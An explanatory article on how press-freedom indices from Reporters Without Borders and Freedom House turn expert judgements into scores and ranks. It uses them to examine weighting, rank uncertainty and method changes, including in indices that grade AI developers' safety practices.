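# Press-freedom indices as a model for scoring AI developers' openness

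## How an index turns judgements into a ranking

A press-freedom index gives each country a single published score for how freely journalists can work there. According to the broadcaster DW, the French organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) has reported on world journalism every year since 2002. It ranks 180 countries and territories. Freedom House (2026), an American organisation, scores 195 countries on political rights and civil liberties, including media freedom. Several groups now grade AI developers, the companies that train and release general-purpose AI models, in much the same way. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices.

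Rating a country's press is like rating an AI company in that the thing being rated is hard to observe. RSF's *Méthodologie détaillée du Classement mondial de la liberté de la presse* (2022) defines press freedom as the effective ability of journalists to choose, produce and spread news in the public interest, without interference or threats to their safety. No instrument can directly measure that ability, or how carefully a company tests a model before release. The rated party also controls much of the evidence. A government decides who may visit its prisons, and a company decides which of its internal test results outsiders see.

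Publishers of such ratings also want to create pressure. RSF calls its ranking "an important advocacy tool", as quoted in Conflits' critical article *The RSF ranking and the blind spots of the non-Western world*. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) argue that spreading such numbers widely exerts social power and can change what states do. They found supporting evidence in the United States' campaign against human trafficking.

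### Indicators, weights and the weighted sum

An index combines many separate assessments into one numerical score for each country or company. Each assessment is called an indicator and covers a single question or criterion, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models. (RSF also uses "indicator" for the five broad categories into which it sorts its questions.) An indicator's weight is the share of the total score that depends on it. A country or company's rank is its place in the order of scores.

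The most widespread way of adding indicators up, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), is the weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

S is the score, each x is the result on one indicator, and each w is that indicator's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The results must first be on a common scale, because it makes no sense to add a number of arrests to a percentage. This is often done by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range, so that the worst performer gets 0 and the best gets 1.

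Take two invented companies and three indicators, each marked from 0 to 100.

| Indicator | Weight | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes its test results | 0.5 | 80 | 50 |
| Lets outsiders test its models | 0.3 | 60 | 60 |
| Protects whistleblowers | 0.2 | 30 | 90 |
| Score | 1.0 | 64 | 61 |

Company P's score is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 64, which puts it ahead of Q. Swapping the largest and smallest weights, so that whistleblower protection counts for half the score, lowers P to 49 and raises Q to 73, even though neither company has done anything different.

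Changing the weights can reorder a ranking of real data too. The OECD ranked 23 countries on a United Nations index of technological achievement using five weighting methods, with the underlying figures held fixed. Korea came fifth with equal weights and second with a method that put nearly half the weight on technology exports and university enrolment. Norway ranged from fifth to sixteenth. Finland came first under all five methods, once jointly, so the top of a ranking can be stable even when lower positions are not.

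According to the handbook, weights are essentially value judgements, whichever method produces them. This is true of equal weights too. If an index has ten questions about publication and four about governance, and every question counts the same, publication accounts for 71 per cent of the score, whether or not anyone intended that.

A weighted sum also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. In the OECD handbook's example, a country with marks of 21, 1, 1 and 1 gets the same equally weighted average as a country with 6, 6, 6 and 6. If the index-maker instead multiplies the marks and takes the fourth root, the uneven country falls to 2.14 while the even one stays at 6. Whether good publishing habits should make up for poor whistleblower protection is a question about values, and an index-maker who simply adds the marks settles it without discussion.

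### Why a rank can mislead when the score does not

A rank throws away the distances between scores. The table below gives five invented countries, with ranks in brackets.

| Country | Starting score | If only E gains one point | If every score falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 (1st) | 80.0 (1st) | 76.0 (1st) |
| B | 52.4 (2nd) | 52.4 (3rd) | 49.0 (3rd) |
| C | 52.1 (3rd) | 52.1 (4th) | 48.5 (4th) |
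| D | 51.8 (4th) | 51.8 (5th) | 48.0 (5th) |
| E | 51.5 (5th) | 52.5 (2nd) | 50.5 (2nd) |

One extra point moves E from last place to second, because four countries score within a point of each other. A could lose 27 points and still come first. In the right-hand column, E's score is a point lower, but E ranks three places higher because the countries near it in the ranking lost more points.

Between 2023 and 2024, Hong Kong's score in RSF's ranking fell from 44.86 to 43.06, but its rank improved from 140th to 135th. Readers who saw only the rank could have concluded that press freedom there had improved.

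### Why experts, and how they differ

Counts need expert interpretation, even though they look more objective than opinions. A year without arrests of journalists can mean that the press is free, or that nobody dares to write anything that might lead to an arrest. RSF's Clayton Weimers told Canadian parliamentarians, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca, that the assessment starts with obvious things, like the murder or arbitrary arrest of a journalist, and goes down to what correspondents on the ground know about the culture of the press. Assessing an AI company's safety report also takes somebody who knows the field, because the number of pages doesn't show whether the tests were demanding.

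Experts disagree for reasons that have different consequences. One reason is that some know more than others. A media lawyer may know censorship law well but be guessing about advertisers' pressure on newspapers. Better evidence helps, as does asking people only about what they know.

Experts also differ in strictness. Two of them can agree on every fact, and on which company is better, while one gives scores in the 70s and the other in the 50s. If every expert rates every company, this has little effect on the ranking, since a strict rater marks all of them down alike. It distorts the ranking a lot when each country has its own raters, because a country can lose places just for having strict ones. Separate raters are hard to avoid in a worldwide index, since few people know both Chad and Denmark well. Freedom House tries to limit the problem by having its analysts defend their proposed scores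 at regional review meetings, in front of staff and outside advisers.

Experts who agree on the facts can also disagree about what matters. Of the two companies above, an expert who cares most about published test results will prefer Company P, and one who cares most about whistleblowers will prefer Q. More evidence won't resolve this disagreement, because it isn't about the facts. Some indices fix the weights in advance, while others leave them to the raters. The Future of Life Institute lets its panel apply discretionary weights, so part of the formula depends on the reviewers' judgement.

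### How far to trust a panel's average

Suppose seven raters grade a company from 0 to 4, and their grades average 2.0 with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.8. The standard error of the average is the spread divided by the square root of the number of raters:

standard error = 0.8 / √7 ≈ 0.30

The standard error is an estimate of how much the average would typically move if the organisers had drawn a different seven people from the same pool of experts. With so few raters, the usual 95 per cent range extends about 0.74 either side of the average, so these grades are compatible with an average across the whole pool of anywhere from roughly 1.3 to 2.7. Quadrupling the panel to 28 would halve the standard error to 0.15 if the spread of grades stayed the same.

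When the same seven people grade two companies, the reliability of the order depends on how much the gap between the companies' scores varies from rater to rater. If all seven put P ahead of Q by 0.2 to 0.4, the order is fairly safe, even if they disagree widely about how good either company is.

The standard error doesn't capture a bias that all the raters share, which matters a good deal when the rated party supplies the evidence. If seven experts read the same company-written report, and the company left out a failed test, all seven will grade too high. If they also agree closely, the standard error will be small and the average will look precise. Only evidence from another source would correct the bias, however many more experts read the report.

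Uncertain scores produce uncertain ranks, often much more uncertain than readers expect. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, measured this uncertainty for the 2018 PISA study, which tests samples of 15-year-olds in many countries. In their data on 37 countries, the United Kingdom came 13th in mathematics. Their method puts a margin of error around the gap between the United Kingdom and each other country, then counts only the countries that are clearly ahead or clearly behind. Six were clearly ahead and fourteen clearly behind, so the United Kingdom could rank anywhere from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could plausibly belong in the top five. Ranks were most uncertain in the middle of the table and much less uncertain at the ends, and Colombia was almost certainly last.

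*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) warns against the "false certainty of exact ranks". One remedy is to report tiers, which are groups of countries or companies whose scores are too close to rank reliably.

The AI grades show why this would be useful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the July 2026 results partly by rank: Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. On a scale that runs to 4.3, the Future of Life Institute's summary gave Meta 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and xAI 0.65. Fifth-placed Z.ai was only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud and 0.23 ahead of xAI. If the gaps between these companies had a standard error of around 0.3, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI would belong in one tier, and readers would learn very little from xAI's seventh place. Google DeepMind, at 2.01, is 0.69 ahead of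 Meta, a much safer difference.

Fixed bands are cruder than tiers, though the two look alike on a map. RSF colours countries by score, with boundaries at 85, 70, 55 and 40. Countries scoring 69.9 and 70.1 therefore get different colours, while countries scoring 70.1 and 84.9 get the same one.

### When the method changes

Most readers want to know whether things are getting better or worse, so scores must mean the same thing from year to year. A method break is a change in questions, weights, raters or categories that makes scores from before and after the change hard to compare.

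RSF made a large change to its ranking method in 2022. DW Akademie describes an older version with 87 questions under six criteria, in which 0 was the best possible score and 100 the worst. Since 2022 RSF has used five equally weighted categories, and 100 is the best score. Readers can correct for the reversed scale by subtracting from 100, but the new questions make scores hard to compare across the change. Between the 2021 and 2022 editions Hong Kong fell from 69.56 to 41.64 (both with 100 as best) and from 80th to 148th. Press freedom there had certainly worsened, since the national security law of 2020 had put several media groups out of business. But because RSF changed its method in the same edition, no one can tell from the two scores alone how much of the 28-point drop came from each.

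National statistical offices face the same problem with their surveys. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2020), in *Measuring Discontinuities in Time Series Obtained with Repeated Sample Surveys*, note that comparability is often an argument for leaving a survey unchanged as long as possible, but that occasional redesigns are inevitable. Freedom House tends to favour continuity. It introduces changes gradually, and its analysts start from last year's score and typically change it only when something has happened in the country. As a result, an old misjudgement can survive for years. A publisher who needs to change methods all at once can score one year under both methods and print both results, which at least shows how much the new method changes the scores.

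### Policy, disclosure and practice

An indicator can measure what an organisation promises, what it reveals or what it does. Stated policy is what a government promises in its laws or a company promises in its documents. Practice is what they do, as shown by conduct, outcomes or outside checks. Hong Kong's stated policy, set out in its Basic Law, is to protect press freedom, but in practice several media groups could no longer publish after 2020. An index based only on constitutional guarantees would have missed this. Freedom House counts both laws and practice, with more emphasis on implementation.

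Disclosure is information that a company publishes about itself. It can concern policy or practice, and an outsider may or may not have checked it. A whistleblowing policy on a company's website is a disclosure about policy. The number of complaints staff made last year, and their outcomes, would be a disclosure about practice, but without an outside check, readers would have to trust that the company reported them accurately.

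Meta shows how much a company's policy can differ from its practice. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well for quality, but that the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which someone promises not to criticise the company. Meta would therefore do decently on an indicator that rewards good policies, but not on one that measures what happens to people who speak up.

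## Reporters Without Borders: a ranking built on an expert survey

RSF tries to measure more than stated policy by asking people who see what happens in practice. In its questionnaire for the 2024 ranking, RSF asked whether the law protects journalists against abusive lawsuits, and whether such laws "make it possible to safeguard the rights they proclaim". Answers to questions like these account for more than nine-tenths of a country's score, and a count of murders, detentions and other attacks accounts for the rest.

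### From answers to a score

RSF's *Methodische Hinweise zur Erstellung der Rangliste der Pressefreiheit* (2026), the method paper for the latest edition, describes a questionnaire in 25 languages, with 124 questions and sub-questions in five categories. RSF gives each country a mark from 0 to 100 in every category, and the country's score is the plain average of the five marks.

| Part of the score | What it covers | Questions | Share of score | Share per question |
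|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Pressure from the state and politicians | 35 | 20% | 0.57% |
| Legal | Censorship, protection of sources, impunity for attackers | 26 | 20% | 0.77% |
| Economic | Pressure through subsidies, advertisers and owners | 26 | 20% | 0.77% |
| Sociocultural | Abuse over gender, ethnicity or religion; taboo subjects | 22 | 20% | 0.91% |
| Safety, by questionnaire | Risk of injury, harassment or losing one's job | 15 | 13.3% | 0.89% |
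| Safety, by count | Recorded attacks on journalists and newsrooms | none | 6.7% | n/a |

Questions within a category count equally, but a sociocultural question counts for 1.6 times as much as a political one because there are fewer sociocultural questions. The paper doesn't explain how RSF turns an answer into points, or how it combines answers when respondents disagree. An outsider therefore can't recompute a country's score, even though much of the formula is public.

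RSF's labels follow the colour bands on its map, with "good" from 85 points, "satisfactory" from 70, "problematic" from 55, "difficult" from 40 and "very serious" below 40. *Press freedom index*, Rajpurohit's explainer for the Indian news site Newslaundry, instead gives the boundaries for the 2023 edition as 85, 75, 65 and 45, which look like the ones RSF used before 2022. In its *2021 World Press Freedom Index* (2021), RSF described journalism as completely or partly blocked in 73 per cent of countries, which matches the 132 countries that scored below 75 that year.

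RSF also gave different question counts for the 2022 edition, 117 in its method paper and 123 in its press release (RSF, 2022).

### Counting attacks

RSF's own staff count attacks during the calendar year before publication. A killing counts 100, a kidnapping or disappearance 50, and a detention between 25 and 50 depending on its length. An assault, an arrest or the closure of a newsroom counts 1. RSF then adjusts the total for population and converts it into a mark:

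x = 0.15 × weighted total / log₁₀(population)

mark = 100 / (1 + x)

For a country of 10 million people the logarithm is 7, and killings alone would have the following effect.

| Killings in the year | Mark for attacks | Points lost from the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 31.8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 6.6 |

The first killing worsens the score by 4.5 points, while going from ten killings to a hundred worsens it by only about a quarter of a point. This curve suits a peaceful country, where one murder is a shock, but it barely distinguishes a bad year from a massacre. Closing a newspaper worsens the score by about 0.14 points if nothing else happens that year, so the index relies on the questionnaire to capture most of the damage when a government shuts down critical media.

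The Netherlands shows how steep the start of the curve is. It fell from 6th place to 28th in the 2022 edition and returned to 6th a year later. RSF (2022) linked the fall to the murder of the crime reporter Peter R. de Vries. Under the formula, one killing in a country of that size can explain at most 4.5 of the 12.4 points the Netherlands lost, but with those 4.5 points it would have ranked about 16th.

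### Who answers

RSF chooses the respondents, who include journalists, academics, lawyers and human rights workers. Célia Mercier, the head of its South Asia office, told the Indian website The Leaflet that RSF updates the list of respondents every year with help from its regional desks and correspondents. She said it looks for a mix of ages, sexes, occupations and regions while keeping the pool "consistent with RSF's values". In the 2024 invitation, which opens with "Dear Friend", RSF describes the ranking as a tool for putting pressure on governments and promises never to publish respondents' names or answers.

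RSF has a good reason to keep its respondents' names secret. In some countries a journalist could go to prison for answering honestly, and without anonymity RSF would soon run out of respondents there. The way it selects and addresses people is harder to defend. A journalist who thinks the government treats the press fairly is less likely to be among an advocacy group's contacts, and a respondent who wants to pressure a government has a reason to answer harshly.

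The ranking is less reliable if this harshness varies between countries. For instance, respondents may be angrier in a country with an embattled opposition press than in one where journalists have accommodated the authorities. Mercier told The Leaflet that many of the questions are structural and avoid the problem. This is true of some questions in the 2024 survey, such as whether the authorities cut off the internet in the past twelve months, which is a matter of record. But the answer to whether "a significant proportion of the media and journalists" is corrupt depends much more on the respondent. V-Dem, a research project on democracy, uses a statistical model to correct for strict or lenient experts, but RSF's method papers describe no such correction.

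### The 2026 ranking

Norway came first for the tenth year running, with 92.72 points, and Eritrea came last for the third, with 10.24. The United States fell seven places to 64th. Among other things, RSF (2026) blamed President Trump's systematic attacks on the press and the detention of the Salvadoran journalist Mario Guevara, whom the authorities later deported. Syria rose 36 places to 141st after the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Niger fell the furthest, dropping 37 places to 120th.

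Syria and Niger moved almost the same number of places in the ranking, but Syria gained 23.6 points and Niger lost only 11.0. Countries' scores are much closer together in the middle of the table than at the ends.

| Ten places apart in 2026 | Scores | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Norway (1st) and Czech Republic (11th) | 92.72 and 83.01 | 9.7 |
| Armenia (50th) and Andorra (60th) | 67.02 and 63.91 | 3.1 |
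| Bosnia and Herzegovina (90th) and Guinea-Bissau (100th) | 54.29 and 51.99 | 2.3 |
| Bahrain (170th) and Eritrea (180th) | 24.84 and 10.24 | 14.6 |

Under the formula above, a single killing could move a country of 10 million people from 90th place to about 107th. The United States fell seven places after losing 2.9 points. That fall is more convincing as part of a trend, since the American score has dropped every year since 2022, from 72.74 to 62.61.

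### What happened when RSF changed its method

RSF built its previous formula in 2013 around six questionnaire categories: pluralism, media independence, self-censorship and working environment, law, transparency and infrastructure. It calculated two totals for each country, one from the questionnaire alone and one in which attacks on journalists made up 20 per cent, and gave the country the worse of the two (RSF, 2013). A year with few attacks therefore couldn't improve a country's score. This was a sensible precaution, since few attacks can also mean that journalists are frightened. The 2022 formula has no such rule, so a country with no recorded attacks gets 100 for that part of its safety mark, whatever the reason.

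Reporters Without Borders introduced the new formula and questionnaire together, and the ranking changed sharply. Twenty-seven countries moved 30 places or more between the 2021 and 2022 editions, whereas none had moved more than 18 places between 2020 and 2021. The table shows some of the larger and odder movements, with the 2021 scores inverted so that 100 is best throughout.

| | 2021 rank (score) | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
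|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 106 (65.38) | 76 (62.67) | 95 (57.89) | 87 (54.80) |
| Uzbekistan | 157 (49.26) | 133 (46.35) | 137 (45.73) | 147 (34.95) |
| Tajikistan | 162 (44.48) | 152 (40.26) | 153 (39.06) | 155 (32.22) |
| Kyrgyzstan | 79 (69.63) | 72 (64.25) | 122 (49.91) | 146 (35.06) |
| Bhutan | 65 (71.14) | 33 (76.46) | 90 (59.25) | 150 (33.50) |
| Hong Kong | 80 (69.56) | 148 (41.64) | 140 (44.86) | 140 (39.49) |

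Nepal climbed 30 places in the 2022 ranking even though its score fell by 2.7 points, because most other countries' scores fell further. The median score dropped by about nine points that year. In its press release for the 2022 edition, RSF advised readers to take care when comparing the new scores and ranks with those of 2021. The British trade publication Press Gazette (2022) repeated this warning but still compared the two years "to give some context".

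Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan improves its place in freedom of speech rating* (2022) reported that the Uzbek president's press secretary, Sherzod Asadov, congratulated journalists on the country's 24-place rise in the index and credited steps taken under the president's leadership. Uzbekistan's score had fallen by about three points, and the Tashkent Times (2022) attributed the rise to the new method. Asia-Plus' *Tajikistan climbs 10 notches in World Press Freedom Index* (2022) reported the better rank and the lower score in the same sentence, along with RSF's finding that government pressure had driven dozens of journalists into exile. In The Diplomat, Catherine Putz's *No, Press Freedoms Have Not Improved in Central Asia* complained that headlines report an improving rank but not the methodology behind it.

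The next edition supported her claim. Novastan's *In Central Asia the freedom of press is in decline* reported that Kyrgyzstan had dropped 50 places in a year and Kazakhstan had dropped 12. By 2026 Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan ranked 146th, 147th and 149th, with scores less than a point apart.

Bhutan's rank swung the most. It rose to 33rd in 2022, which puzzled many Bhutanese journalists, then fell to 90th in 2023 and 147th in 2024, and its score dropped 39 points in those two years. According to The Bhutanese's *RSF corrects miswording in Bhutan report and explains the press ranking drop*, RSF said that the 2023 fall reflected real deterioration, especially in the media's finances and independence, but also a "recalibration of indicators" after the 2022 reform. If so, the method was still changing after 2022, and comparing 2022 with 2023 also needs some care. Nine countries moved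 30 places or more in 2023, and twelve did in 2024, so the ranking has remained more volatile than it was before the reform.

Hong Kong is different because there is so much evidence of decline from outside the index, including the closures of media groups and the 20-year prison sentence given to the publisher Jimmy Lai. If the new method lowered Hong Kong's score by nine points, as much as the median fell, about 19 of the 28 points it lost in 2022 reflect its own decline. This estimate is rough because the change of method didn't affect every country equally. Hong Kong's rank is better evidence, since it fell 68 places and has never got back above 135th, whereas the Netherlands recovered its old position within a year.

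A lasting fall in rank can still come from a change in method, if a country keeps scoring lower on the new questions than it would have on the old ones. Kuwait dropped from 105th to 158th in 2022 and was still 136th in 2026. Nobody can tell from the scores how much of that drop reflected a real decline in press freedom. RSF could have helped by publishing the answers to any questions that appeared in both questionnaires.

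### Is press freedom at a 25-year low?

RSF headlined its 2026 results with the claim that press freedom is at its lowest point in 25 years. It reported that the average score had never been so low, and that the share of countries rated "difficult" or "very serious" had risen from 13.7 per cent in 2002 to 52.2 per cent.

The series behind this claim has several breaks. RSF's *Detailed methodology* (2007) describes a questionnaire of 50 questions covering 169 countries. According to IndiaSpend's *Why India Fell From 133 To 142*, RSF asked about 43 issues in 2010 and later moved to 83 questions. The scale from 0 to 100 dates only from 2013. The list of countries has also changed. No whole number of countries out of 180 comes to 13.7 per cent, so the figure for 2002 must describe a different set. RSF was more careful in 2021, when it said that its global indicator had deteriorated by 12 per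 cent since 2013, the year it introduced that indicator and the method it was still using.

RSF's published scores show how much of the recent decline coincides with the last break. The right-hand column applies the current 55-point boundary to every year.

| Edition | Median score | Countries below 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 69.0 | 22% |
| 2021 | 68.3 | 24% |
| **2022 (new method)** | 59.1 | 39% |
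| 2023 | 59.2 | 41% |
| 2024 | 56.4 | 47% |
| 2025 | 55.0 | 50% |
| 2026 | 54.3 | 52% |

The median score has fallen by 14 points since 2021, and about nine of those points were lost in 2022, when RSF changed its method. Any comparison that spans 2022 includes this drop. DW's *World press freedom hits new low as authoritarianism rises* (2026) reported that only 17 countries had improved their scores since 2013 and that 163 had declined. A country with a typical drop in 2022 would have needed to gain about nine points over the other years to match its 2013 score.

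The scores still support a weaker claim, that press freedom is lower now than in 2013. Even if the new method caused the entire drop in 2022, scores fell from 2013 to 2021 under the old method and by nearly five points from 2022 to 2026 under the new one. Press freedom would have had to improve a great deal between 2021 and 2022 to offset those declines, and nobody suggests it did. The evidence for the years before 2013 is much thinner. RSF's method papers for 2022 and 2026 describe no way of converting older scores to the present scale, and without one the scores can't establish a "25-year low".

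### India's objections

India ranked 161st in the 2023 edition, nine places below Afghanistan under the Taliban. In 2026 it ranked 157th, one place below Palestine (Newslaundry, *Palestine freer for journalists than India*, 2026). The Government of India has told parliament that it rejects the ranking because of its "very low sample size", its questionable and non-transparent method, and the little weight it gives to the fundamentals of democracy. A minister repeated the complaint about sample size in July 2024 (Newslaundry, *Asked about press freedom, Centre points to rise in periodicals*, 2024).

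The claim that the sample is tiny goes back at least to *Deciphering the World Press Freedom Index* (2020), an article on the site of NITI Aayog, the government's think tank. Saumya Chakraborty, a consultant giving her personal views, wrote that 18 organisations and about 150 correspondents, along with researchers, jurists and activists, answered the questionnaire for 180 countries. That made roughly one respondent per country. Daniel Bastard, head of RSF's Asia-Pacific desk, told Rajpurohit that the data was "totally made up", that 150 "does not correspond to anything", and that close to ten people answer for each country, or about 1,800 in all.

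In its 2013 method paper, RSF said it had sent the questionnaire to 18 partner associations and its network of 150 correspondents. It also listed journalists, researchers, lawyers and activists as recipients without giving their number, so dividing about 170 by 180 countries does not give a fair estimate of the sample.

Ten respondents is still a small sample. RSF doesn't publish how far they disagree, but if their scores for India had a standard deviation of 10 points, the usual 95 per cent range would extend about 7 points either side of the average. India's 2023 score of 36.62 would be compatible with anything from about 29 to 44, and with any rank from roughly 144th to 171st if other countries' scores stayed the same. A sample of that size can show that India is in the bottom quarter of the table, but not that it belongs in 161st place rather than 152nd.

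The charge of opacity is partly right. RSF publishes its questions, category weights, formula for attacks, and each country's scores in the five categories. It withholds the respondents' names, their answers, and the number who replied from each country. Publishing names could endanger people, and in a country with very few independent journalists even anonymous answers might identify someone. Publishing the number of respondents and a measure of how much they disagreed would carry much less risk. When the Al Jazeera Journalism Review's *RSF's World Press Freedom Index* (2026) raised such details, RSF replied that identities had to stay confidential, which doesn't explain why the number of respondents should. In a survey reported in Business Bhutan's *RSF Ranking of Bhutan Out of Touch with Ground Realities*, journalists in Bhutan commonly asked for larger samples and a more transparent choice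 of respondents.

Bastard answered India's complaint about the fundamentals of democracy by saying that RSF judges the situation of the press, not the political system. The complaint therefore doesn't address what the index measures, since a country with competitive elections can still jail reporters.

A better objection would have been that India has 1.4 billion people, so more journalists work there and more of them are harmed. RSF's adjustment for population corrects very little of this. One killing lowers the score for attacks to 31.8 in a country of 10 million, and to 37.9 in India, which has 140 times as many people. But the count of attacks contributes at most 6.7 points to a country's overall score. If RSF had given India a perfect 100 for attacks in 2023, the country would still have ranked no higher than 145th. Its low rank comes mainly from the survey responses.

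Mercier told The Leaflet that Afghanistan had risen four places in 2023 only because other countries fell, and that its own score had decreased. But in RSF's published scores, Afghanistan rose from 38.27 to 39.75. She also said that Afghanistan's safety score had improved because so many journalists had left the country and so many outlets had closed. The pre-2022 rule kept this sort of improvement out of the count of attacks. In 2024 Afghanistan's score fell by more than half, to 19.09, and its rank fell to 178th, although the Taliban had been in power since August 2021. The Indian government was right to find the comparison strange, but the mistake was more likely in Afghanistan's score than in India's. India's score also fell in 2024, to 31.28.

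India and Palestine were 0.13 points apart in 2026. Seven countries and territories, from Cambodia in 151st place to India in 157th, scored within 1.4 points of one another. With about ten respondents each, they belong in a single tier. Replacing exact ranks with tiers would remove the basis for the headline about India and Palestine.

### The complaint of Western bias

Palestine's score also raises the question of what RSF counts, and against whom. By RSF's count, the Israeli army has killed more than 220 journalists in Gaza since October 2023, yet Palestine's score rose 4.7 points in 2026. According to Newslaundry, RSF attributed the rise to the October 2025 ceasefire, and the gains came mostly in the political and economic categories. Palestine could rank above India despite so many killings partly because, in RSF's formula for attacks, killings after the first ten in a year barely affect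 the score.

An article in the Al Jazeera Journalism Review argues that RSF's questionnaire reflects Western conditions. It says the political questions mainly cover pressure from a country's own government, while journalists in poorer or occupied countries may face foreign armies, donors or companies. It adds that Israel fell only four places in 2026, to 116th.

The criticism of how RSF handles occupation is sound, and RSF's earlier method supports it. The current count covers attacks committed in each country or territory, so when Israeli forces kill a journalist in Gaza, Palestine's score falls. In 2013 RSF also counted an occupying power's abuses against that power, in a separate category for respect for press freedom on foreign territory. The current formula has no equivalent. Restoring the category would be a modest change, and it would hold the occupying power responsible, as most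 readers expect.

Other parts of the complaint are weaker. The article describes the experts who oversee the method as European, but the group listed in RSF's method paper includes professors in Miami and Cape Town. It also notes that public bodies, including European governments and the European Union, supplied 65 per cent of RSF's funding in 2024, and that Sweden and France rank high. But France, whose development agency is one of the funders, came 25th in 2026, behind South Africa, Namibia and Fiji. Its rank is hard to reconcile with favouritism towards donors, though it doesn't rule out a subtler bias. Chakraborty objected in the NITI Aayog article that the Nordic countries come top even though their governments subsidise the press. But RSF's economic questions are about favouritism in handing out subsidies, and a government can avoid favouritism by following published rules.

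Mercier's general answer to the charge of bias was that a panel of researchers and advisers helps to ensure that the questions have "universal and global relevance". Yara Hawari of the Palestinian policy network Al-Shabaka told the Al Jazeera Journalism Review that she doubts any questions could. She argues that RSF shouldn't use the same measures for Palestine, which doesn't control its own borders, as for Norway or Sweden. Rewording the questionnaire wouldn't fully answer her objection, because a ranking of 180 countries needs one set of measures for all of them.

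## Freedom House: adding up points to 100

Freedom House's analysts give each country points on a fixed list of questions, without sending a questionnaire to journalists, and the points add up to the score. In the index it still publishes, the points on every question are public from the 2013 edition onwards. Readers can therefore check the sum and see which answers changed, but they can't do either with RSF's published scores.

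Freedom House has scored the press in two indices. Freedom of the Press began in 1980 and dealt only with the media. Its last edition came out in 2017 and covered the events of 2016. Freedom in the World goes back to 1972 and still appears every year. It covers political rights and civil liberties in general, and one of its 25 questions is about the media. Freedom of the Press scores ran from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), whereas 100 is the best score in Freedom in the World.

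### The points are the weights

Freedom House's *Freedom of the Press Research Methodology* (2017) lists 23 questions in three groups, each with a maximum number of points.

| Group | Questions | Maximum points | Most heavily weighted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 8 | 30 | Constitutional protection (6); laws that restrict reporting (6) |
| Political | 7 | 40 | Control over news content (10); intimidation and violence (10) |
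| Economic | 8 | 30 | State ownership of media (6) |

Each question's maximum number of points served as its weight. The maximums added up to 100, so the question on violence against journalists, with a maximum of 10, accounted for up to a tenth of the score. It counted five times as much as the question on access to official sources, which had a maximum of 2. Freedom House rated a country's press Free if it scored 0 to 30, Partly Free at 31 to 60, and Not Free at 61 or more.

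Freedom in the World uses simpler scoring. Every question is worth 0 to 4 points, so a group's weight depends only on how many questions it has. The right-hand column breaks down the United States' latest score, from Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026).

| Group | Questions | Maximum points | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral process | 3 | 12 | 11 |
| Political pluralism and participation | 4 | 16 | 14 |
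| Functioning of government | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| **Political rights** | **10** | **40** | **32** |
| Expression and belief | 4 | 16 | 13 |
| Association and organisation | 3 | 12 | 11 |
| Rule of law | 4 | 16 | 11 |
| Personal autonomy | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| **Civil liberties** | **15** | **60** | **49** |
| **Total** | **25** | **100** | **81** |

The American total fell from 84 to 81 in a year because of three one-point cuts. Freedom House took a point off for gridlock in Congress and the president's claims to act without it, another for weaker safeguards against corruption, and a third for reprisals against people who expressed political views. The new score was the lowest for the United States since the 100-point system began in 2002, and the same as South Africa's, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026). Anyone who thinks the fall was unfair knows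 which three decisions to dispute. RSF took 2.9 points off the United States in its own 2026 edition, but critics can trace that drop only as far as the five category scores.

An extra question on forced changes to a country's ethnic make-up can subtract up to 4 points, so the lowest possible total is −4.

Freedom House also sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. This status gives political rights and civil liberties equal weight, although political rights have 40 points and civil liberties 60. Each political-rights question therefore counts for 5 per cent of the status and each civil-liberties question for 3.3 per cent, whereas every question counts for 4 per cent of the total score. The media question is one of the civil-liberties questions, so it counts slightly less towards a country's status than towards its total score.

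### What one question can register

After Freedom of the Press ended, only the media question remained in the yearly scores. Freedom House's *Freedom and the Media Research Methodology* (2019) describes a global report on press freedom that took its scores from this question alone. The question has twelve sub-questions on topics such as censorship, self-censorship, insult laws, owners' interference and violence. These only guide the analyst, and the country gets a single mark from 0 to 4 for the whole question.

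With five possible marks for 195 countries, at least 39 countries must share the same mark, so the marks can't produce a full ranking. That avoids the false precision of separating 151st place from 157th, but a scale this coarse also misses a lot of change. The American mark for media freedom stayed at 3 in 2025, although by Freedom House's own account, recorded assaults on journalists in the United States rose that year from fewer than 90 to 188, the Associated Press lost access to presidential venues because it wouldn't rename the Gulf of Mexico, and Congress cut off federal money for public broadcasting.

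That decision may have been defensible. Arrests of journalists fell from about 50 to 35, and several outlets fought the government in court. But one point is a quarter of the whole scale, so the score could only stay the same or change by a lot. The old index allowed up to 10 points for intimidation alone, so a bad year could have changed the score by a point or two.

### Who decides the points

The 2026 edition had 134 analysts and 28 expert advisers for 195 countries and 13 territories. Analysts work from news, academic studies, reports by campaign groups and governments, and their own contacts. They draft the text and propose the points, which then go to the regional review meetings. Staff also compare the scores with those of countries elsewhere in the world, and they decide the final scores. Freedom of the Press worked in much the same way. In its last year, it had more than 90 analysts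 and seven regional meetings, followed by comparisons across regions.

At these meetings, participants can compare the drafts for two neighbouring countries and notice if one analyst was stricter than the other, whereas RSF's respondents never see the answers from neighbouring countries.

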